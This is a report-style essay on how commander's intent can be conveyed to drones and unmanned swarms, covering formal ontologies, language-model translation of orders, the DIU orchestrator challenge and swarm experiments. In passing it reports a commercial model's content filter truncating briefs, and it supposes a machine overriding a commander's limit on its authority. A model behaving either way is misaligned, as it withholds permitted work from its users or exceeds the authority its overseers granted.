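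RECITAL's categories are not always distinct. In *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) use the example of a chief executive who wants to see the top three candidates for a job within 30 days and then choose one. They label both "urgency" and "my decision" as expressives, but the second is a limit on authority. A machine that stored it as a matter of style might treat it as a preference and override it to act faster.

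*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) concentrates on testing an order before anyone launches a vehicle. Its Mission Execution Ontology comes from the Naval Postgraduate School, with funding from the arms manufacturer Raytheon. An ontology is a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Staff first write the order in a form that both people and machines can read. Software then uses Semantic Web standards, formats that let programs reason over statements from many sources, to check whether the order is logically coherent. Next, a simulation shows whether the vehicle could carry it out. Staff revise the order and repeat these steps until it is ready to use.

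Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty:

- An unmanned vehicle helps to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard.
- A vehicle finds and tracks a drifting lifeboat, far from its commander.
- A vehicle catches up with pirates who are attacking a merchant ship, warns them, and uses lethal force if the situation warrants it.
- An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit the electromagnetic signature of a warship.

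In one version of the hospital-ship mission, a swarm of robots reacts immediately to the signal and attacks a friendly or neutral ship, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other version, the order requires a person to confirm what the ship is and authorise lethal force. The main safeguard is therefore human approval, so a vehicle that has lost its link has to hold its fire. That is a sensible default for weapons, but it does not help a jammed surveillance drone decide whether to leave a road.

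The Operationalized Intent framework describes how a commander or operator wants a job done. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, found very little research on how operators intend to do a task, though plenty on what they intend to do. The framework has a hierarchy of quality goals and a list of constraints on execution. For the drones at the bridge, the quality goals might include staying hidden, keeping a clear picture and saving battery.

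Operators change the priority of such goals as the situation changes, so writing down every ranking in advance is impractical. One of Schneider's models has nine goals, which can be ranked in 9! = 362,880 orders if there are no ties. Schneider therefore tried to have software estimate the operator's current ranking from mission data. This ranking serves some of the same purpose as expressives, but it can change within a mission, whereas Gustavsson's style entries describe the commander in general.

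George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* borrows from computer networking, where an administrator states what a network should achieve and software works out the settings. An ontology supplies the terms for the commander's intent. The machine reasons about the intent with first-order logic, which can express claims about all or some members of a group, and with Allen's interval algebra, which describes how periods of time relate. To choose systems that could achieve the intent, the project uses graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and multi-attribute utility theory, a way of scoring options against several goals.

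### The bridge operation, slot by slot

The table below encodes the convoy operation in simplified form. The first four rows follow the 2008 rule, and the last two add RECITAL's rules and authority.

| Slot | Entry for the bridge operation |
|---|---|
| Expanded purpose | P1: deliver supplies in order to enable the brigade's attack at 12:00 |
| Key tasks | K1: detect any enemy force that can reach the crossing before 06:00. K2: warn the battalion at least 20 minutes before that force could arrive |
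| End state | E1: convoy on the far bank by 06:00. E2: no enemy force within 4 km of the convoy |
| Expressives | Risk-taking: low. Use of force: low |
| Rules | R1: drones stay out of the neighbouring unit's airspace. R2: drones use no weapons |
| Authority | A1: if the radio link fails for two minutes, drone 1 may assign new watch areas |

Filling in the slots requires decisions that the English version left open. "In a position to attack" has become "within 4 km," which is well beyond rifle range but well within artillery range. Someone also had to choose the 20 minutes in K2 and the two minutes in A1. But A1 improves on the original statement of intent, because without it the drones could have a perfect description of the purpose and still lack permission to follow the enemy column when the radio is jammed.

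A checker is most useful when several people contribute to an order. Suppose the convoy will be on the bridge from 05:30 to 06:00. The operations officer writes that the crossing must take place *during* the drones' watch, so the drones arrive before it starts and stay until it is over. The officer who manages the airspace writes that the watch must end *before* friendly artillery starts firing through the same air. The artillery officer plans to fire from 05:40 to 06:10. If C is the crossing, W the watch and A the artillery fire, the order now contains three relations from Allen's algebra:

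$$C \text{ during } W, \qquad W \text{ before } A, \qquad C \text{ overlaps } A$$

The first two relations imply that C comes before A, because the convoy finishes crossing during the watch and the watch ends before the firing starts. But under the third, the firing starts while the convoy is still crossing. No timetable can satisfy all three, and the checker can report this hours before launch and list the conflicting statements. Each statement is reasonable by itself, so a tired staff might easily miss the conflict. A person still has to decide whether to move the artillery fire, delay the convoy or do without the drones.

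The check also depends on correct definitions. Tolk and colleagues define "X during Y" to mean that Y starts before X starts and ends before X ends. The second condition should be that Y ends *after* X ends. This is presumably a slip, but a program using their definition would accept a watch that ended at 05:39, with trucks still on the bridge.

Now suppose the staff writes E2 in the same way as the airport example, as the absence of a report. The commander wants no enemy to be able to attack the convoy:

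$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Enemy}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{CanAttack}(x, \text{convoy})\big)$$

The order instead requires that there be no report of an enemy on the north road:

$$\neg\exists r\,\big(\text{Report}(r) \land \text{EnemyOnNorthRoad}(r)\big)$$

The second statement is grammatical and consistent with the rest of the order. It was a fair approximation while everyone expected the enemy to use the north road, but it remains true when the column turns off towards the ford. Jamming makes it even less likely to become false, because no report can get through. A machine that used it to check its end state would record success while the enemy approached the convoy from the side.

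Semantic Web standards offer some protection here because they use an open-world assumption, under which a claim isn't false merely because it is missing from the data. A lack of reports would therefore leave the enemy's position unknown. But that doesn't help if the order defines success by the contents of the drone's own message log, because a search that finds no report there does show that the log contains none. Even if the staff writes E2 as the commander meant it, the machine still has to decide what to do when the answer is "unknown."

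### What formal statements are good for

People can verify a formal order before launch and audit it afterwards. If drone 1 leaves the road, an investigator can trace the move to K1 and A1 and see which sensor report triggered it. An investigator can't trace a neural network's decision as directly from its weights.

However, the audit covers only what somebody has written down, and writing down more is hard work. Tolk and colleagues consider the condition that supplies are sufficient for an attack. A machine needs this stated as amounts of fuel and ammunition. The fuel depends on the terrain, the weather and the type of operation, and the ammunition depends on the enemy and on how well trained the soldiers are. Each dependency needs another rule. Uncertain reports are also difficult to represent. "Approximately 10 to 12 soldiers, likely hostile" has several possible meanings, and Tolk and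 colleagues regarded this problem as unsolved.

Systems may respond differently to the same message, even if it is complete and correct, because each has its own program for carrying out a task. One make of drone might respond to "observe north road" by circling overhead, and another by landing on a roof with its camera running. Tolk and colleagues suggested attaching a decision matrix to the message, a table that specifies what to do when a given event happens during a given activity. With 10 activities and 30 events, the table has 300 cells, and it still does not cover unforeseen events.

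Formal languages suit the parts of an order that set limits, such as airspace, timings and who may decide what. They are less suited to stating the order's purpose, which commanders include to cover situations they could not list. A formal statement of purpose can still help a machine detect that a task no longer serves its goal, but only if the stated links between the task and the goal include whatever changed.

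Commanders could avoid much of the work by writing in ordinary language and letting software extract the formal entries, but the software might mistranslate what they wrote. In an article published on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, McDermott and Folds called it impractical to convey intent to software in free text, because that would need language processing "far in excess of what is currently available."

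### How far each design got

Battle Management Language progressed furthest, mostly in simulation. Developers connected an early prototype to APLET, a French simulation system. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published a first version for multinational use in 2014 and later replaced it with a broader standard called C2SIM. Such a language is relatively easy to use in a simulator because the simulator's designers have already decided what can happen in it.

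Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues (2009), in *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism*, offered their model to the same standards effort. Gustavsson's doctoral thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, reports a series of demonstrations with existing command systems and simulators, and concludes that such systems can exchange, display and execute intent. Gustavsson and Hieb (2013), in *The Operations Intent and Effects Model*, proposed the model for mixed forces of humans and robots. The demonstrations are good evidence that software can transfer the entries between systems. They did not test whether a machine would choose what its commander wanted after the plan broke down, which Shattuck tested with officers.

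Schneider had operators rank their quality goals at several points during simulated missions with remotely piloted aircraft, while disturbances gave them reasons to change their priorities. An algorithm estimated the rankings with what Schneider calls "heuristically acceptable accuracy," meaning that it met rule-of-thumb thresholds. The study did not test the constraint list.

The Mission Execution Ontology got as far as simulation. Brutzman and colleagues recommended that the Navy qualify unmanned vehicles much as it qualifies sailors, starting with rescues close to the ship and ending with missions where the enemy is trying to deceive the vehicles. RECITAL produced a prototype interface, and George Mason University describes its project as still in development, without results. None of these researchers reports a commander using their system to pass intent to an unmanned vehicle in an operation.

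## Turning plain language into goals and constraints

Free-text orders became practical very soon after McDermott and Folds ruled them out. A language model can now fill in the slots of a formal order from an ordinary sentence within seconds, so a commander no longer has to learn a special grammar. But the translation takes several steps, and each tends to fail in a different way.

Suppose the platoon leader at the bridge says over the radio, "Drone two, watch the ford and warn me if anything crosses before six, so nobody surprises the convoy." The table shows how the software processes that order at each stage.

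| Step | What the software does | Typical error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Transcribes the order | Mishears a short word | "Drone too" matches no vehicle, or the wrong drone responds |
| Extraction | Sorts the words into goals and constraints | Drops a phrase or invents one | The reason for the watch disappears, or an altitude appears that nobody gave |
| Grounding | Ties words to map objects and vehicles | Picks the wrong object | The drone watches a ford two kilometres downstream |
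| Planning | Chooses routes and timings | Meets the request but breaks a limit | The route crosses the neighbouring unit's airspace |
| Restatement | Tells the human what will happen | Repeats the words instead of the plan | The leader hears "watching the ford" and approves the wrong ford |
| Execution | Flies the plan | Continues after events have overtaken it | The leader's screen shows a drone on station that jamming cut off long ago |

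### From a spoken order to a flight plan

Orders to drones contain many short words, which are easy to mishear. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting errors with synthetic speech. They generated commands in 14 voices with 11 accents and made a noisy copy of each recording. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and a small language model on a local computer extracted the action and the drone or team it was meant for. Across 10,000 trials, the model got both right 70 percent of the time with clean audio and 63 percent with noisy audio.

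In clean audio, the model identified the action in 91.5 percent of trials but the addressee in only 75 percent, often because the recogniser had written "too" for "two" or "read" for "red." The model had help from rules that correct such confusions. Without them, it got both parts right in only 51 percent of clean-audio trials. Even in noise, the recogniser got long, distinctive words such as "altitude" almost always right, but it did badly with "zoom", so an armed force could probably avoid some errors by choosing better call signs. The test was harsh in some respects, because Ameri and colleagues deliberately left the addressee out of some commands, and even people found some of the synthetic speech hard to follow. But it did not include speakers who were tired, shouting or under fire.

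Some mistakes came from ambiguous wording rather than sound. In this system, "abort" ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, while "suspend" makes it hover. An operator who says "stop what you are doing" could mean either. Ameri and colleagues propose that the software ask the operator to repeat a command if its confidence is low and to confirm the command if its confidence is moderate. Critical commands would always need confirmation. They acknowledge that a system that asks too often would be unusable.

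The extraction step can keep only information that fits its output format. Ameri and colleagues' format has four entries: the action, the addressee, optional details such as a location, and a confidence score. The platoon leader's phrase "so nobody surprises the convoy" doesn't properly fit any of them.

More expressive formats can have the same gap. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses a language model to translate instructions for a robot into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at given times, and people trained in formal methods check the translation. The instructions cover places, deadlines and the order of subtasks. Two hours of watching the ford while staying out of a neighbour's airspace might become:

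$$\Box_{[0,120]}\,\text{in}(\text{FordWatchArea})\;\land\;\Box_{[0,120]}\,\neg\,\text{in}(\text{NeighbourAirspace})$$

The box and its subscript mean "at every moment from minute 0 to minute 120." A drone satisfies this formula by staying in its assigned place, even if the enemy is now crossing somewhere else. The formula could therefore translate the task perfectly and still leave out the reason for it.

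Strachan warns in *Team Players* that language models also tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, while robots need precise tasks. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which concerns spacecraft rendezvous, tries to prevent this by instructing the model to extract only what the operator stated and leave every other field blank. This rule is sensible for an altitude or a time limit, but commanders rely on subordinates to fill gaps. A later step therefore still has to fill the blanks from recorded context, and ideally show the commander what it filled in.

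Grounding errors are hard to see because the output looks normal. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) gives the example "Fly over the west side of the bridge and take a photo," which software can split into an action, a place and a type of mission. If two bridges are within range, the drone may photograph the wrong one even though the split is correct. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade has been introducing AI in all its staff sections. Bell thinks language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and are therefore poor at developing courses of action. Engineers can leave the geometry to conventional planning software, as Ameri and colleagues do, but the language model still has to identify the right bridge for that software.

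A plan may do what the user asked and still break a rule, even when everything in the request has been identified correctly. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested four small language models on ten commands to networked battlefield devices. Under strict scoring, some models failed because their plans satisfied the request but violated an operational policy, in one case a rule about coverage. A more lenient score could pass the same plan if it met the overall monitoring objective. Which score is right depends on whether the coverage rule was a constraint or just part of the method, because disciplined initiative allows a subordinate to change the method but not to break a constraint. One model, Gemma-2B, succeeded every time under both scores. With only ten commands, though, a model that fails one new command in four would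 still get all ten right about 6 percent of the time.

The restatement is the commander's best chance to catch these mistakes before launch. Suppose each of the four steps before it is right 95 percent of the time and that errors are independent. Then about 81 percent of orders (0.95⁴) reach the restatement intact, and 19 percent contain a mistake. If the commander catches four in five of the faulty orders, fewer than 4 percent of all orders go ahead with a mistake. But the commander can spot a wrong ford only if the software restates the plan, preferably on a map, because the original words will sound right when read back even if the plan is wrong.

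### Finding intent in a paragraph

Commander's intent is longer than a drone command, and its parts are not neatly labelled. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023), partly funded by the U.S. Office of Naval Research, was an early attempt to extract goals and constraints from whole paragraphs. It used Risk, a board game in which players fight over territory with troops. Participants saw where two opponents had placed their troops, then placed 14 of their own. They rated six goals, such as maximising battles, on a scale from −100 to 100 and chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on the Red continent. They then described their strategy in prose, using about 99 words on average. The 230 participants produced 1,053 examples.

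Tambwekar and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to recover the goals and constraints from the prose and the troop placements. For each goal, the model chose one of five bands on the scale. They compared it with 114 human readers and with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 30 examples kept out of the training data.

| Reader | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
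|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 (46%) | 5.53 (69%) |
| Human readers | 1.87 (31%) | 4.28 (54%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 (35%) | 3.80 (48%) |

The trained model clearly beat the human readers, but it had learned from about a thousand examples how writers used the scales, whereas the human readers saw one worked example. Two players could write the same sentence about wanting battles when one meant 40 and the other 90. Guessing bands at random would get an average of 1.2 goals right out of six, so the human average of 1.87 may reflect a confusing scale more than a poor grasp of strategy. Tambwekar and colleagues note that participants wrote their descriptions after filling in the form, which may have led them to use more of its vocabulary.

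A larger problem for military use is that the study defines commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints, without separately including the player's reasons for them. A taste for battles is closer to what Gustavsson called expressives than to a purpose.

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, built a tool to interpret intent that commanders write in free text. They built it because AI planning tools may soon test many courses of action in a simulator, and somebody currently has to program the commander's intent by hand to define what counts as success. The tool analysed the language and grammar of the statement to find the relevant information and showed the commander a visual restatement of it. It also produced a measure of effectiveness, a formula that a computer can use to score each plan against the intent.

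Schadd and colleagues proposed a numerical metric for how well the tool had understood an intent, and they showed the results to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were "positively surprised" by the level of understanding and appreciated the chance to check it. This is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy, because the commanders' surprise depends on how little they had expected.

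Checking whether commanders prefer the plans that score highest would be more informative, because a measure can include every part of the intent and still weight the parts badly. Suppose a measure for the bridge gives one point for each truck that gets across and one for each enemy vehicle the drones detect. A plan that gets 20 trucks across and detects 5 enemy vehicles scores 25. A plan that gets 12 trucks across and detects 15 enemy vehicles scores 27, so the simulator recommends it even though eight fewer trucks get across.

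### What current models miss in an order

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) later gave twenty much stronger language models a harder test. It presented ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents that included orders, intelligence and the commander's guidance. Some reports were unconfirmed, and some figures conflicted. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Another model then graded the analyses against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by planning experts.

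The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated in a single document, 49 percent for points that required combining several facts, and 33 percent for judgements the model had to infer. The models did fairly well on constraints (72 percent) and on the higher headquarters' mission and intent (66 percent). They did worst at identifying what information the commander would need before making later decisions (31 percent).

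Six in ten failures were omissions. In one scenario, an American force must protect Cuban civilians, which is also supposed to weaken the regime. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. A commander would find nothing obviously false in the brief, but it lacks the link between the task and its purpose, which a subordinate needs when the task stops making sense.

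These results matter for designs such as the one in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), which proposes using a language model to extract both the tasks stated in an order and the additional tasks a commander would infer from the intent of commanders one and two levels up. Models are much better prepared to extract the stated tasks than the inferred ones.

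It isn't clear how far the models fall short of people. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not collect human-written briefs for comparison. Four experienced planners graded 190 of the same items and split two against two on 26, so the correct answer is sometimes debatable. The 3,000-word limit on the models' briefs explains some of the omissions but probably not most. On a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, removing the limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078 and GPT-5.4's by 0.123. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference.

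The content filter of Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine briefs mid-sentence and without explanation, across two of the crises. This failure was specific to commercial models, and any force that builds its command software on one should test for it before a war.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon now wants to buy an orchestrator, software that handles the whole pipeline from one person's instruction to coordinated tasks for many unmanned vehicles. It must accept voice, text and touch commands and work with any type of vehicle. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a prize challenge for the software with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with up to $100 million in awards and a 25 January deadline for applications (DIU, 2026).

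The challenge runs in sprints, short rounds of development and testing that get progressively harder. Companies can enter only before the first sprint, and those that fail one drop out. Successful companies can move straight to follow-on contracts. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes guidance that required companies to be ready for testing within 10 days of selection, with the later stages following over six months. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* lists five phases, which run from software development to real-world tests and eventually include finding and engaging targets. This is much more demanding than earlier Navy events. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes one event in which about a dozen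 boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another in which the manoeuvres were choreographed.

Under the guidance, the orchestrator must also work with an intermittent connection and may eventually have to run without cloud access. It must give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control." Without that picture, a commander may think a jammed drone can still receive a recall order and send friendly troops into its path.

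Most public information about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. SpaceX and xAI, which announced their merger in February 2026, are reportedly working together on the entire project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected companies, but only to translate commanders' speech into digital instructions. Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, even though its submission had succeeded, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology.

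Several defence officials likewise told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour. The two are hard to separate, because a model translating "keep that ship away from the convoy" has to set a minimum distance, which partly determines what the drones do.

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's report of the announcement, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes an evaluation of whether operators can task, manage and understand mixed fleets of vehicles, with results to be made public once the challenge is complete. The results were still unpublished in early December, so there are no error rates to compare with those of Ameri and colleagues.

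### Intent, or tasking in plain language?

DIU describes the orchestrator as a way to translate a "battlefield commander's intent" into machine execution. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities." Strachan thinks this wording implies operational intent as well as tactical commands. The wording partly supports this reading, because a desired effect is close to an end state, and priorities can settle some trade-offs that the order does not mention. But Donovan's list does not include the purpose.

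The sample commands are even narrower. One is to place five craft "in echelon left," a diagonal formation. Another is for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and await further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo." Strachan cites a third from DIU: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure."

All of these are tasks. The shadowing order lets the machine choose the route, and the order about Line Bravo covers only a contingency that someone thought of beforehand. If an enemy column goes around the end of the line and makes for the ford, the vehicles have no reason to move. A commander could give them one by adding "because nobody must surprise the convoy," but only if the software keeps those words and uses them to choose actions. Even Hepworth and colleagues, who are more optimistic than most about mission command for machines, write that a real mission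 would need a machine-usable encoding of the commander's intent in addition to the actions and constraints.

On the published evidence, the challenge calls for tasking in plain language, with some freedom over method. That would still be very useful to a sergeant who has to direct 20 drones and has no time to work through menus. The requirement to cope with lost links may push companies towards something closer to intent, since a swarm that has lost contact can't receive new orders. The Pentagon could test whether the vehicles act on intent by making an order obsolete halfway through a sprint and watching what they do.

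### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Software might also learn what commanders want by watching what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first well-known algorithms for this in 2000. In its basic form, the task is to find a reward function *R* such that, for every alternative policy π,

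$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi_E\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

π_E is the expert's policy, *s* and *a* are the situation and action at time *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The formula requires the expert's behaviour to earn at least as much reward, on average, as any other behaviour.

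Many reward functions meet this condition. A function that gives zero reward for everything meets it, because all behaviour then scores the same. If two functions meet it, so does every weighted average of them, because the inequality holds for each function and therefore for their weighted sum. The behaviour alone is not enough to choose among the candidates, so researchers add assumptions, for example that simpler rewards are more likely.

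Suppose software infers a commander's goal from where the commander sends drones in exercises. The goal could be to watch the north road or, more broadly, to detect any force that heads for the bridge, and the software starts by giving each a 50 percent chance. While the enemy uses only the north road, the commander would keep the drones there under either goal, so the chances are still 50–50 after ten exercises or a thousand. Then the enemy turns towards the ford in one exercise. Assume that a commander with the broader goal would redirect a drone 90 percent of the time, and one who cared only about the road would do so 10 percent of the time. If the commander redirects a drone, the probability of the broader goal rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent.

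Armed forces could therefore design exercises in which the likely goals require different actions, though they would have to identify those goals first. They could also train systems on language as well as behaviour. In 2019 Justin Fu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to train a network that turns a written instruction into a reward function. A commander who explains why the north road matters may resolve the ambiguity without further exercises.

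People's mistakes are harder to handle. A commander who leaves every drone over the road may want them there or may not have noticed the column. Software cannot distinguish these cases without a model of what the commander knew. If it learned from the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment who wrongly stuck to their assigned mission, it would infer that the mission was their only goal.

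## Breaking a higher purpose into tasks for a team of machines

Software that has worked out a commander's goals, from an order or from watching exercises, still has to turn them into tasks for particular vehicles. Human staffs do this level by level, which is how the battalion's convoy led to an order for three drones to watch the north road. Each step makes the instruction easier to carry out but leaves out part of the reason for it.

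### Three drones and two routes

Suppose the enemy will take the north road with probability 0.7 and the ford with probability 0.3. Each drone detects a force on the route it watches with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Three drones on the road will all miss a force there with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so they detect it with probability 0.936. But they see nothing at the ford, so their overall chance of giving warning is only 0.7 × 0.936 = 0.655. Moving one drone to the ford lowers detection on the road to 0.84 but raises the overall chance:

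$$0.7 \times 0.84 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.768$$

Now suppose a late report reverses the picture, and the odds become 0.2 for the road and 0.8 for the ford.

| Drones on road / at ford | Chance of warning, odds 0.7 and 0.3 | Chance of warning, odds 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 0.655 | 0.187 |
| 2 / 1 | **0.768** | 0.648 |
| 1 / 2 | 0.672 | **0.792** |
| 0 / 3 | 0.281 | 0.749 |

Keeping all three drones on the road is the best plan only if the enemy is more than about 86 percent likely to come that way.

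A team given only the task "watch the north road" cannot find the better allocation. It measures success by the chance of detecting an enemy on that road, which falls from 0.936 to 0.84 when a drone leaves, whatever the odds. To find the better allocation, the team needs an estimate of the odds and the platoon's purpose, which is to warn of any force that could reach the crossing. The battalion's purpose, two levels up, matters if the crossing stops being important. For example, if the battalion diverts the convoy to another bridge, a 0.792 chance of spotting an enemy near the old one is of little use.

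### Task networks

Planners have long used hierarchical task networks to break large tasks into small ones. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, describe the usual form. A vehicle can execute a primitive task directly, such as flying to a point. A compound task, such as giving early warning, needs a method for replacing it with smaller tasks. Methods can have preconditions and specify the order of subtasks. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain and the vehicles can execute them without violating a constraint.

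A small network for the bridge might look like this:

```
get convoy across
  give early warning
    method A (if the enemy is expected on the road):
      drones 1, 2, 3: fly to road, watch, report
    method B (if the enemy may use either route):
      drones 1, 2: fly to road, watch, report
      drone 3: fly to ford, watch, report
```

At 04:00 the planner chooses method A because its precondition holds. If it sends the drones only their own line of the plan, they cannot switch to method B later, because nothing on board records that watching the road was one way of giving early warning. Keeping the whole tree on the vehicles helps, because a drone could then change to method B when it detected the column turning. Filippone and colleagues describe multi-robot systems in which local supervisors each manage part of a plan and repair it when something fails, which also reduces the need for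 radio contact.

It could not invent a method C, though. People usually write the methods by hand, and *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) lists the time this takes as a drawback, although researchers have developed ways to learn methods from data. A task's name also doesn't specify what counts as success. Goal task networks, which *GRAVITAS* (2019) uses to plan for autonomous systems, therefore include goals and subgoals as well as tasks. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, 2026) uses task-network planning to form new goals that serve higher ones. These designs keep more of the purpose, but somebody still has to supply the top-level goals.

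### Calling a play

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued that people can delegate to machines only if both share a hierarchical model of the tasks. They based their design on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players already know what it involves.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes an operator who selects "Airfield Denial" for a team of unmanned combat aircraft, and must then choose a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software has a template for such missions, with a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and can fill in the rest. An operator can get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify everything down to the take-off.

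Miller distinguishes five things a supervisor can hand over, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty.

| The supervisor provides | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible |
| A plan | Follow it regardless of the outcome, or report that this is impossible |
| Things to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if not |
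| Things to include | Include them if possible, and report if not |
| Values for different outcomes | Choose whatever gives the best total value |

A drone that keeps circling over an empty road has done its job if it was given a plan, but not if it was given a goal. Miller's prototype handled plans and things to include, but not goals. Its shared model contained only tasks and left the goal of each task implicit. Miller thought that a representation explicitly linking plans to goals could fix this. In a real-time version, the planner would also report when a plan was no longer likely to accomplish the larger plan it belonged to, so that a human could reconsider if the radio link still worked.

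In a playbook, a play's short name conveys a lot of shared knowledge, but not why the commander chose that play today. Suppose the commander orders drones to "watch the road" mainly so that the enemy will see them on the north road and expect the convoy to use a different bridge. A drone that stayed hidden, as it normally should, would defeat the purpose.

### Bidding for tasks

Once a plan requires watching the road, software has to decide which drone to send. In market-style allocation, the software announces the task, each vehicle calculates a bid from its position, battery and sensors, and the best bid wins. If the bids reflect only the resources each drone would use, the market will select the drones that use the least, even if the road isn't worth watching.

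But bids can also reflect the purpose if each drone bids the amount by which it would raise the overall chance of warning. Under the original odds, the first drone on the road adds 0.42, the second 0.168 and the third 0.067, while the first at the ford adds 0.18. Taking the highest bid each time sends one drone to the road, one to the ford and one to the road. This is the best allocation, with a 0.768 chance of warning. When the odds reverse, the first two drones at the ford add 0.48 and 0.192, and the first on the road adds 0.12. The same auction then sends two drones to the ford and one to the road, for a 0.792 chance of warning.

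The drones need no information about the convoy, because the bidding formula contains the relevant part of the purpose. Somebody has to write that formula and keep the odds up to date. The drones would also keep bidding for positions around the bridge after the battalion sent the convoy elsewhere.

### What OFFSET found

The largest public tests of these ideas come from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, operated swarms of small air and ground vehicles in mock towns on military training sites. The final exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

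In that exercise, one Northrop Grumman operator controlled 174 vehicles, as Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. The programme divided missions into tactics, tactics into simpler behaviours called primitives, and primitives into algorithms. A person translated the mission into tactics. One opening plan used nine tactics and 14 sketched markings, such as zones and routes, to start three waves of scans and deployments. A separate swarm commander decided what to do next and told the operator.

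Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the Raytheon team. Its commander could name a tactic and a building, and software would pick nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, "like a quarterback would in the NFL." Sensors and a workload model estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, and classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour in 17 hours. But the study had only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system, so ordinary soldiers might find it harder.

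When Raytheon's ground vehicles finished a job, they waited where they were for another, and its aircraft flew back to the launch area. Northrop Grumman's vehicles sometimes sat idle because the operator could not generate new work for them. Taranta and colleagues blame hardware errors and insufficient automation, probably rightly. Still, a human scout who knows what the platoon is looking for can finish with one building and move on to the next without an order.

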